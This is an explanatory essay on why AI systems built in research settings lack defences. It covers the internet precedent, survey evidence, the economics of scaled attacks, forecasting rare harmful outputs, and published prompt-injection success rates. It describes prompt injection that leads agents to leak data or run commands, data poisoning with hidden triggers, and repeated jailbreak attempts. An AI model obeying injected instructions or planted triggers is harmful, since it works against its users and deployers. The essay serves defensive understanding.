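# Security failures in AI systems that were designed without accounting for large-scale attacks

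## What does it mean to build an AI system without attackers in mind?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and the software, files, data and hardware around it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the model as one component among sensors, storage and other programs. They argue that an attacker who already has access to those other components will often find it easier to tamper with them than to fool the model with mathematically crafted inputs.

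Building an AI system without attackers in mind means making choices that are safe only if everyone who touches the system means well. Much of the software around AI models began in research settings, such as a university group or small team, where users know and trust one another. In those settings it is reasonable to let any colleague start a job on the shared machines, to open any file a colleague sends, and to train on whatever data is available. The same assumptions become unsafe when the software is released to thousands of users on the public internet.

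### The basic terms

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what needs protection. The engineers who write the internet's standards set theirs down in 2003. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) recounts that it assumes the computers at both ends of a conversation have not been compromised and the attacker controls the connection between them. It is normal for a threat model to leave out some attacks, provided that somebody chose which ones. According to *The Internet Threat Model*, a guide for people who design encryption protocols, designers who never decide which attacks to ignore typically end in "complete deadlock".

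A trust boundary is the line between what a system accepts without checking and what it must verify. If a laboratory lets anyone on the office network submit a job, the boundary is the edge of that network. Systems usually enforce the boundary with authentication, which means checking who is making a request before acting on it, for example by asking for a password. A computing cluster that starts any job it receives has no authentication. A server is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it, whether or not anyone has broken into it. A researcher who moves a demonstration from a desktop computer to a rented cloud machine with a public address may well have exposed it without noticing.

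Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. It is among the worst outcomes of an attack, since the attacker can then do almost anything the hijacked program had permission to do. Smith and Ingram give the example of LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. One of its components, meant for arithmetic, ran text as Python code, so an attacker could write a question that made it run malicious code.

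That flaw has the number CVE-2023-29374. A CVE is an entry in the public register of known software flaws, and many entries describe flaws that no attacker has ever exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers have exploited, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates it does not.

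CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws now includes AI software. *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the new entries included LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many different language models. US federal agencies have to act quickly on such entries. They had until 23 November 2026 to act on four flaws that CISA added on 20 November, according to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026). Because the catalogue only lists flaws with a clear remedy, it probably undercounts weaknesses common to language models in general, for which there may be no update to install.

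### The early internet as a precedent

The internet's design goals had a similar gap in the 1980s. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven goals for the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had sponsored. In order of importance, the network had to keep working when parts of it failed, support several types of service, accommodate many kinds of underlying network, allow distributed management, be cost-effective, make it easy to attach a machine, and account for who used what. Security is not among them, and when Clark annotated the paper in 2013, he found it "somewhat odd that the word did not even come up". The designers did expect a hostile environment, since the network was for military use, but the paper treats lost equipment as breakdown and never suggests that a user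 might be malicious. When Clark proposed a new list for a future internet around 2008, he put security first.

The Internet's designers kept the middle of the network simple and made the machines at the ends responsible for delivering data reliably, so a badly behaved machine could hurt the network as well as itself. Clark wrote in 1988 that they accepted this because the first experiments involved only a few kinds of machine, which the experimenters could control. He later commented that they had anticipated the problem but "had no view as to how to think about it".

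The Morris worm, a self-copying program named after its author, Robert Morris, began to spread from machine to machine on the evening of 2 November 1988. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes four ways it got in: a debugging feature in a mail program, a flaw in a program that looked up information about users, guessable passwords, and "trusted host" lists, which let users move between listed computers without a password. By early morning it had reached most of the major US research centres. The press reported 6,000 infected computers, apparently by extrapolating to the whole internet from MIT's estimate that a tenth of its own machines were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The worm destroyed no files, and university staff had cleared it from most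 machines within 48 to 72 hours (Reynolds, *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, 1989).

The lesson for AI is that the network kept habits suited to a few hundred machines as it grew to tens of thousands. A network database listed about 200 computers in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. Researchers often looked after these computers part-time, and users told GAO that managers at research sites were often not very concerned with security. Some of the reluctance to change was also principled. After the worm, the Internet Activities Board, a technical group concerned with the network's standards, warned that security might be "counterproductive if it inhibits the free flow of information". People who share AI models and data openly will recognise this worry.

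The comparison has limits because the worm did not break the protocols. According to GAO, the networks only carried it, and the flaws lay in programs and habits on the attached computers. The worm therefore cannot be attributed simply to the protocol designers forgetting security. Clark told SC Magazine that the founders had "underappreciated how important application design was to security", which fits the worm better than the list of seven goals does.

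The early designers also had a better excuse. Encryption then came in a separate, expensive box, according to a recollection in the same article, and Vint Cerf, one of the protocols' designers, doubts that people would have adopted a network that required it. Cerf had spent five years on the project and "wanted to get it built and tested", according to The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding "father" Cerf*. Someone who puts an AI server online today can add encryption and a password check with free, standard software. The flaws that the worm exploited were easier to repair, however. Programmers at Berkeley posted fixes for both by late the next day, but nobody has a comparable fix for a language model that follows instructions it should ignore.

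### Missing, outdated and badly implemented threat models

"They didn't think about security" can describe three quite different situations. In some projects there is no threat model at all, because nobody asked who might attack. LangChain's arithmetic component looks like an example. Running model-written code is a sensible way to get sums right if the person asking the question only wants the answer, and the design has no obvious place for a person who wants something else. (This is a guess from the result. Designers rarely write down what they failed to consider, and even Clark found it hard to reconstruct his own group's state of mind 25 years later.)

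Other systems have a threat model that was right for the laboratory but became wrong after release. One example is the trusted host lists, of which GAO says, "This is not a software hole". It describes them as a convenience for local networks where people use many computers in their work. If the same few people run all the machines, asking for a password at every step protects very little. But once a worm is inside one machine, the same list gives it a way into the next. The code contained no programming mistake and stayed the same while its surroundings changed. Users of Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many computers, have had much the same problem more recently.

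Other failures come from sound threat models with bad implementations. The programmers who wrote the user-lookup program that the worm attacked knew it would receive requests from strangers, but they didn't include a check on the length of a request. In AI, the developers of Keras, a library for building models, recognised that a model file might be malicious and added a "safe mode" for opening one. But they also kept support for files from older versions, and Smith and Ingram explain that this left a way around the protection.

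The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A bad implementation needs a patch. When the threat model is outdated, there may be nothing to patch because the program works as intended, so somebody has to change the defaults, add authentication or move the system back to a closed network. If there was never a threat model, somebody has to write one before anyone can say what counts as a flaw. Some cases fit more than one category. The mail program's debugging feature let remote users send it programs to run, which Reynolds counts as an implementation error. One could equally call it a developer's convenience that should not have been included in the released version.

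### Large-scale attacks

A large-scale attack is one repeated many times, or aimed at many targets, with little extra effort for each. A thief who wants the files of a particular company has to study that company, and fails if its defences hold, whereas someone who attacks at scale does not mind which targets give way. The Morris worm tried machines that its current host trusted, machines listed nearby and machines at randomly guessed addresses. It also tried obvious passwords, which works much better against a whole university than against one careful person. GAO cites an earlier study of over 100 password files in which up to 30 percent of passwords could be guessed from little more than the account name.

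Attackers sometimes don't have to choose their victims, because the victims come to them. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, so people who installed PyTorch's daily test version in the usual way could get the malicious package, which collected user names and personal files and sent them out. An attacker can also make repeated attempts on a single target, for example by trying thousands of different wordings on one language model until one works.

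Internet engineers have had to revise their assumptions to account for large-scale attackers. Barnes, in a document for the Internet Architecture Board, describes an idealised eavesdropper who could compromise communications "at Internet scale" without being detected. A small research laboratory with nothing worth stealing is obscure enough to be fairly safe from a thief who chooses a specific victim, but obscurity does very little against a program that tries every address. Even a very low success rate adds up over enough attempts.

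### What research designs trust

Designers who work in a research setting tend to trust the network, the files, the data and the text that a model reads. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* divides the problem differently, listing six places where AI systems fail. It claims, without giving figures, that most real failures start in the "glue code" that joins the parts together rather than in the model. Much of what it lists involves one part trusting whatever it receives from another.

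Trust in the network means that a server acts on any request that reaches it, on the assumption that only colleagues can reach it. There may be no password, or one password for everybody. The assumption fails once the server is exposed to outsiders, and attackers do target such servers. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* reports that on 23 November 2026 CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

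A trained model is a file, and researchers share models much as they share papers. Many of those files use Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when someone opens the file. This hardly matters between colleagues, but investigators found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Others were still turning up a year later despite new protections. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that cares more about how well models perform than about how safe they are. They cite no survey for their claim about priorities, but the persistence of a well-known flaw is some evidence for it.

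Most organisations trust public or commercial datasets that they did not make and cannot fully inspect, because collecting and labelling examples is expensive. This makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker places material in training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which a poisoned model mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. Ordinary testing can miss hidden triggers like this because the model behaves normally most of the time.

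Text differs from the other cases because the early internet had no real equivalent. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it consults as words, and the words in a document can read like a request. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could let the documents guiding the model cause it to leak data. Developers often trust what the model writes, too. RAND's list of common failures includes internal tools that accept commands from a model without checking them. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take actions over many steps. If an agent reads web pages and can also run commands, whoever writes a page it reads may be able to influence which commands it runs.

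## Why do research settings produce systems without defences?

Leaving a defence out of a research system saves time immediately, and the outsider who might exploit the gap may never appear. The usual explanations for missing defences are that colleagues trust one another, careers depend on results, laboratories release prototypes unchanged, few people stay to maintain them, and many builders never trained in security. All are plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

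### Trust among colleagues

A password check protects very little among colleagues who are all allowed to use the same machines, but somebody still has to set it up, hand out the passwords and find out why an overnight job failed to log in. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that people adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage they expect from the attack. Leaving out authentication is therefore sensible when an attack is very unlikely. The same reasoning lay behind the trusted host lists that helped the Morris worm to spread, and the developers of Ray have documented that they expect users to run it on a trusted network. These cases show that some designers left out checks on purpose, but not how common that is.

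Trust can't be the whole explanation, because companies that sold software to strangers made similar omissions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the Code Red worm hit Microsoft in July 2001 through a one-line error in web-server code that ran by default. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws, and its engineers then created routine security checks that much of the industry later copied. Microsoft presumably had the money and staff to do this earlier, but insecure code had not yet harmed the company enough to make it act.

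### Rewards for results

Researchers get credit for publishing an idea before their rivals, or for a model that scores higher on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Putting a password on the server that runs the test doesn't raise the score. These incentives are probably the most popular explanation for the missing defences, but direct tests of it are hard to find. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that security was secondary to getting the system to work. But practitioners may never publish anything, so the study doesn't show whether the pressure to publish leads researchers to neglect security.

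Kakkad and colleagues also asked 12 professionals what security measures might do to a machine learning project. About two-thirds thought the biggest effect would be on the model's accuracy. If that belief is common, it would discourage anyone whose reputation depends on accuracy from adding security measures. The belief is true of some defences that change how a model learns, but a password on a server does not affect accuracy.

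### Prototypes that other people build on

There is much better evidence that people build on what others release. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Of these, 88.8 percent used open-source code, and 48.1 percent took models from outside their organisation and trained them further on their own data. Only about a quarter said they used no outside models. The survey did not measure how many of these releases began as research prototypes.

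People who build on a release may assume that someone has already checked it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, only two built their machine learning systems from scratch. Many security analysts expected toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to have already been tested against attacks, perhaps because companies like Google and Facebook had released them. No organisation chose an attack on its suppliers or on the software it depended on as the one that would hurt it most. Less than three years later, someone planted the malicious package that affected users of PyTorch's daily test version.

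Safety labels can have a similar effect. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a survey of 62 practitioners, who saw pairs of code snippets that differed only in whether a safety option was on. Their answers suggest that such options influence how safe people think it is to load a model. The sample is small, but the result is a little worrying because Keras's "safe mode" could be bypassed.

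Much less is known about maintainers, the people who fix a program after its release. In a common account, a student writes the code, graduates and leaves it to whoever has time. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that universities are better placed to demonstrate flaws than to "ship and maintain" protections, but gives no figures on staffing. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17 percent of respondents worked in teams of fewer than three people. Team size had no statistically significant relation to whether outsiders could reach a team's model or data, which is slight evidence against the idea that small teams are careless. However, a survey of working teams can't cover projects whose team has broken up, which are the projects the common account describes.

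### Training in security

The interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues predate ChatGPT and today's AI agents, so they are now mainly of historical interest. At each organisation, the interviewers spoke to a model developer and to whoever was responsible for security (sometimes the same person). Only 5 of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware.

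The sample had no start-ups, and most of the organisations were large or worked in fields such as finance, health and cybersecurity. Such organisations are probably better prepared than average, so others may have been less prepared. But people who know little about attacks on models can still know about ordinary security. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports 15 interviews, in which 13 people mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords and encryption, and 8 mentioned a defence specific to machine learning.

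In a more recent user study by Kakkad and colleagues, five of the 12 industry participants had encountered vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. Participants with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning was not significantly linked to concern. In a separate study of 15 students who were keen on security, nine had learned about attacks on websites from security contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way.

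A study of 12 people can show that something happens but not how often. Even if the 12 had been a random sample of the industry, a standard 95 percent confidence interval around "5 of 12" would extend from about 15 to 72 percent. But the researchers recruited them through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni, and people who answer such notices probably care about security more than most. The evidence for links with participants' backgrounds is also weak. The study ran six tests, and neither of the results for security would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The result for work experience in machine learning missed the significance threshold so narrowly that one or two different answers might have changed the finding.

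The survey by Grosse and colleagues is more than twenty times larger, with a margin of error of about 6 percent, and its results complicate the case for training. Respondents who knew more about security or AI security were no more likely to restrict access to their models or data. Perhaps training makes people worry without giving them the power to change anything. Or, as the researchers suggest, the business may decide who gets access, since a company that sells answers from a model has to let customers ask questions, however much its engineers know. Access is therefore a rough measure of how well a team defends itself. Still, there is little evidence so far that security training changes what people build.

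### Attack papers and defence papers

Zhang argues that security researchers have the wrong incentives to make up for what builders leave out, because their field rewards people more for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. To measure this, Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 review papers and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 to 1. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could work out the ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 to 1. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals, and by 1.12 to 1 in AI ones.

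These ratios depend heavily on the choice of reviews. One review, about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, about mathematical guarantees that a model will withstand small changes to its input, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out the first review would remove most of the surplus of attack papers. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews reflect how reviewers see the field, which may differ from what the field produces.

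Zhang's account of the incentives is more convincing than the count. An attack paper succeeds if its method breaks one version of one model, often under favourable conditions. For instance, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the model learns from one example at a time. A defence has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slow or inaccurate. Every new model gives attackers a new subject for a paper, while a defence paper may be discredited a year later when somebody breaks the defence. Companies tend to keep their protections private, so the public record probably understates how much defensive work goes on.

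Zhang sets out two serious objections. The first is that a field may need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, in which case a surplus of attack papers is healthy. Zhang replies that the gap between attack and defence papers widened from 2017 to 2022, when one would expect a maturing field to close it. The second is that many defences exist but few are practical enough to use.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives some support for this by comparing 59 academic papers with 21 AI agents in actual use. Three fairly simple measures were common among the agents: limits on what the agent can reach (16 of the 21), asking the user to approve actions (15) and written rules (14). None of the 21 used labels that mark how far to trust each piece of data, or a model that checks every action against the user's original request.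 The abstract calls these two the most heavily studied approaches, but the paper's own table lists 13 papers on written rules, against 8 and 5 for the two unused methods, so researchers and companies differ less than the abstract suggests.

Zhang's argument can't explain why a system lacks a password, since password checks are decades old and adding one takes no new research. It is more useful for problems such as prompt injection, where developers may not find a reliable defence to install.

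### Do real attackers do what researchers study?

Another criticism is that academics have studied the wrong attacks. Many of their papers rely on gradients, which measure how a model's output would change with each small change to its input. An attacker can use them to find a barely visible change to a photograph that makes a model misread it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against gradient-based attacks.

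Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving such calculations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the researchers found decades-old tricks in a small group of the others. They also examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, in which the first- and third-place teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

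Apruzzese and colleagues give an economic explanation, which is that an attacker picks the cheapest method that works. Academic papers seldom consider this. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about the claim in their title that real attackers don't compute gradients. Their closing slide said, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attack that works by going unnoticed may also never appear in a database of incidents.

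Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what an outsider could do to their systems. Only 4.1 percent gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which gradient attacks normally need. The share rose to 34.6 percent for attacks that require only submitting inputs. Most papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data, which was true for at most about a tenth of respondents. Many papers also assumed that an attacker could send a model a moderate number of queries, whereas practitioners tended to allow none, fewer than a hundred, or an unlimited number. The researchers concluded that academic work is often "too generous" to the attacker, but that all six types of attack they examined were possible in some real systems.

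Later evidence mostly supports the complaint about gradients. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, reports that the literature on AI security is large but documented incidents are relatively few. Attackers still prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software that their victims install. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) finds no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions. But both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so they partly repeat the earlier finding and shouldn't count as fresh confirmation. CISA's catalogue is more independent. Its recent AI entries, including LiteLLM and MONAI Label, are programs that people use around models, though the catalogue would probably miss an attack on a model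 itself.

Prompt injection is the main reason to think that attackers target models. Pustozerova and colleagues show a growing number of incidents involving language models and AI agents. They also list several CVEs in products such as Microsoft's and GitHub's assistants, though a CVE alone doesn't mean that anyone exploited the flaw. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Microsoft's security response centre considers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. The paper gives no figures for this claim, so the number of incidents is unclear.

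If Microsoft is right, some attackers now target the model itself, which looked futuristic in 2020. Attacking a model used to take mathematics and privileged access. Language models made it easier, because attackers can do it by writing sentences, without gradients or a copy of the model. The economic argument therefore holds up better than the impression that models are safe from ordinary criminals.

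### When leaving out defences is reasonable

A research group can have good reasons to build a prototype with no defences. A prototype tests whether an idea works, and if it doesn't, any time spent protecting the prototype is wasted. Its builders often don't know who will use the finished system or what for, so they would have to guess who might attack it. A defence against the wrong attacker takes effort and may give later users false confidence. The internet's designers made a similar choice when they left out encryption. EU lawmakers have also accepted some of this reasoning, and their AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for research.

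Not every weakness in a model has to be fixed in the model itself. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented attacks that supposedly happened in the real world. In some, a real attacker would not have achieved anything worthwhile. In others, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The paper argues that people who deploy such systems can often manage the risk without repairing the model. A researcher might therefore spend a year hardening an experimental model against attacks that nobody would attempt.

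This defence of the researchers depends on their stating that the prototype is safe only among trusted users, and on the prototype staying in the laboratory. The statement takes a few lines of documentation, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. Keeping the prototype in the laboratory is harder, because good scientific practice includes publishing code. Apruzzese and colleagues want code published so that others can find the mistakes, and complain that only half of the papers they examined came with it. Once the code is public, anyone can put it on a server, including people who never read the warning.

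Researchers who publish a clear warning leave the job of protecting the system to whoever deploys it. But some of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected their suppliers to have done this already.

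## What changes when an attack is repeated thousands of times?

Many people neglect basic security for years and come to no harm. In 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, and only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. In a paper that year, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that this was because most attacks cost too much to use on most people.

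The argument depends on how an attack's costs grow with the number of users. A scalable attack costs nearly the same however many users it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news report on Herley's paper, uses phishing as an example. Once an attacker has the infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes effort for each user. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of getting into a bank account by learning the name of the customer's dog. This may work occasionally, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

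Because targeted attackers reach far fewer people, they have to get more from each victim. They can do this only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. Suppose 99 people own $1,000 each and one person owns $901,000. The average is $10,000, and only one person is above it. An attacker who needs above-average victims has no reason to target the other 99, however careless they are.

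A small research group's server is usually too obscure to interest a targeted attacker, but a script can attack it as easily as any other machine. A flaw in a program's default settings is the same on every copy, so a script that works on one will probably work on many others. That may be why even a specialised medical tool like MONAI Label is in CISA's catalogue.

### When a mass attack pays

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the general rule that an attacker who wants money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its average cost. The average has to include the failures, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. A simple version of the rule is that an attack on N targets pays when

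N × v × g > F + N × c

An attack on N targets is profitable when v × g > c + F/N, where v is the share of targets that yield anything, g is the gain from each of those, F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, and c is the additional cost of each target. As N grows, F/N approaches zero, and the attacker only needs v × g to be larger than c.

The following table compares two attacks. All the numbers are invented.

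| | Targeted attack | Scripted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets (N) | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost per target (c) | $500 | $0.01 |
| Fixed cost (F) | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Share that yields (v) | 1 in 4 | 1 in 200 |
| Targets that yield | 5 | 5,000 |
| Gain per victim needed to break even | $2,000 | $4 |

The targeted attacker is fifty times more likely to succeed against any given target but loses money if victims are worth less than $2,000 each. At $20 per victim, the targeted attack brings in $100 and loses $9,900, while the scripted attack brings in $100,000 and makes a profit of $80,000.

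A small obstacle to every attempt can do more to stop the attack than a fix made by many of the users. In the same example, if half of the vulnerable users fixed the flaw, the attacker would still make $30,000. But if the cost per target rose from 1 cent to 11 cents, the attacker would lose money overall, because the average target brings in only 10 cents.

Herley thinks that people underestimate the attacker's costs. If attacks really cost nothing, spam would overwhelm all other traffic. Only a minority of attack types are scalable, and those that are tend to be conspicuous, which alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals. Turning access into money is also hard. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on, and each accomplice is good for only one or two transfers. Criminals who sold access to hijacked computers reportedly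 got $100 to $180 per thousand machines, or at most 18 cents each. At that price the scripted attack in the table would lose money. (A server with expensive AI processors is probably worth a good deal more than a home computer was then.)

Targeted attackers also have to find the right victims. Suppose that one person in 100 is worth attacking, and that some clue, such as an address or occupation, picks out a group of whom 90 percent are. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, Bayes' theorem implies that the same clue is right about 0.9 percent of the time. (Herley gives 0.09 percent, using an approximation that is inaccurate at high probabilities.) Attackers looking for exposed servers usually have an easier problem, since a scan can often identify the software that a machine runs.

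The condition applies only to attackers who want a profit. A government or a rival company might accept a loss on every target to get one thing it wants.

### The chance of at least one success

Repetition also turns rare failures into likely ones. Suppose that an attack has probability p of working on each try, and that the tries are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. To get the chance that all n tries fail, multiply 1 − p by itself n times, which gives (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

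1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 5,000. A developer who tests the same system 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure.

But the formula assumes every target has the same p, which is rarely true. Suppose half of the targets have p = 0.002 and the other half cannot be breached. The average is still 0.001. After 1,000 tries at each target, the attacker has breached 86 percent of the vulnerable half and none of the rest. That is 43 percent of all targets, compared with 63 percent if every target had p = 0.001. More tries don't help much, because the total can never exceed 50 percent.

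Here the average overstates the attack's success and hides the 86 percent risk to the vulnerable half. But if an attacker tries 1,000 of these targets once each and will settle for any of them, the average correctly gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The risk therefore depends on whether the attacker keeps trying one target or moves on to the next.

An average can also make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a language model's safeguards nine times out of ten, and the other 9,999 never work. The average success rate is 0.009 percent, and by the formula, an attacker with 100 random tries has less than a 1 percent chance of success. But once somebody posts that wording online, anyone who copies it has a 90 percent chance of success on the first try. Attackers who learn from their failures also violate the formula's assumption that tries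 are independent, because their later tries are more likely to work.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people may send it billions a day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be.

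Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, so it can miss a small chance that a query the model almost always refuses will work. The direct way to measure elicitation probability is to send the same query many times and count the bad answers. For most of their experiments, they instead calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation.

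They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and look at how the maximum rises as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, predicts that under fairly general conditions, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10^8 tries and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4, so the exponent halves. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. The developer could have predicted these harmful answers even though the original test produced none.

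To check the forecasts, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, testing two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

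These results are good but uneven, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of these errors were on tiny probabilities, where a large factor makes little practical difference. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sent queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and looked for useful instructions in its answers. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

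Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single reply. They used the earlier formula with a different p for each query, multiplying together the chances that each query fails to get a harmful answer and subtracting the product from one. The overall chance could be high even when no single query worked reliably. A developer who blocks the few most effective queries may therefore still face a large risk from thousands of less effective ones.

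Another experiment resembles the comparison between targeted and scripted attacks. A tester with a fixed budget would have to choose between a few queries written by a better model and many more written by a cheaper one. In one example, the better model wrote more effective queries, but ten times as many from the cheaper model did more damage. The forecasts identified the right model 63 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 54 percent from always making the more common choice. When the difference was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79 percent of the time.

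The method is better suited to growth in ordinary use than to a determined attacker. The queries in each forecast came from the same source as those in the test, and nobody adjusted them after seeing the model's replies. The largest set was also at most about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of queries are extrapolations.

### Prompt injection after one attempt and after many

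Some developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models. VentureBeat reported unusually detailed figures from the system card, a document of test results, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent had succeeded by the 200th. With the safeguards, 57.1 percent had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

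The formula for independent tries overestimates the attacker's success here. If every attempt had a 17.8 percent chance, the attacker would reach 79 percent after eight attempts and would be practically certain to succeed by the 200th. The real figure was still below 80 percent after 200, so some of the test situations must have been much harder to breach than others, as in the example where half of the targets were safe. Even so, a developer who published only the first-attempt figure would have left out most of the successful attacks. Because the results also differed between the graphical interface and the coding environment, no single percentage can describe how safe the model is.

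Models released after Opus 4.6 seem to resist these attacks better. In September 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack comes through material the model reads. According to OpenAI figures from August 2026, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05 percent of direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average.

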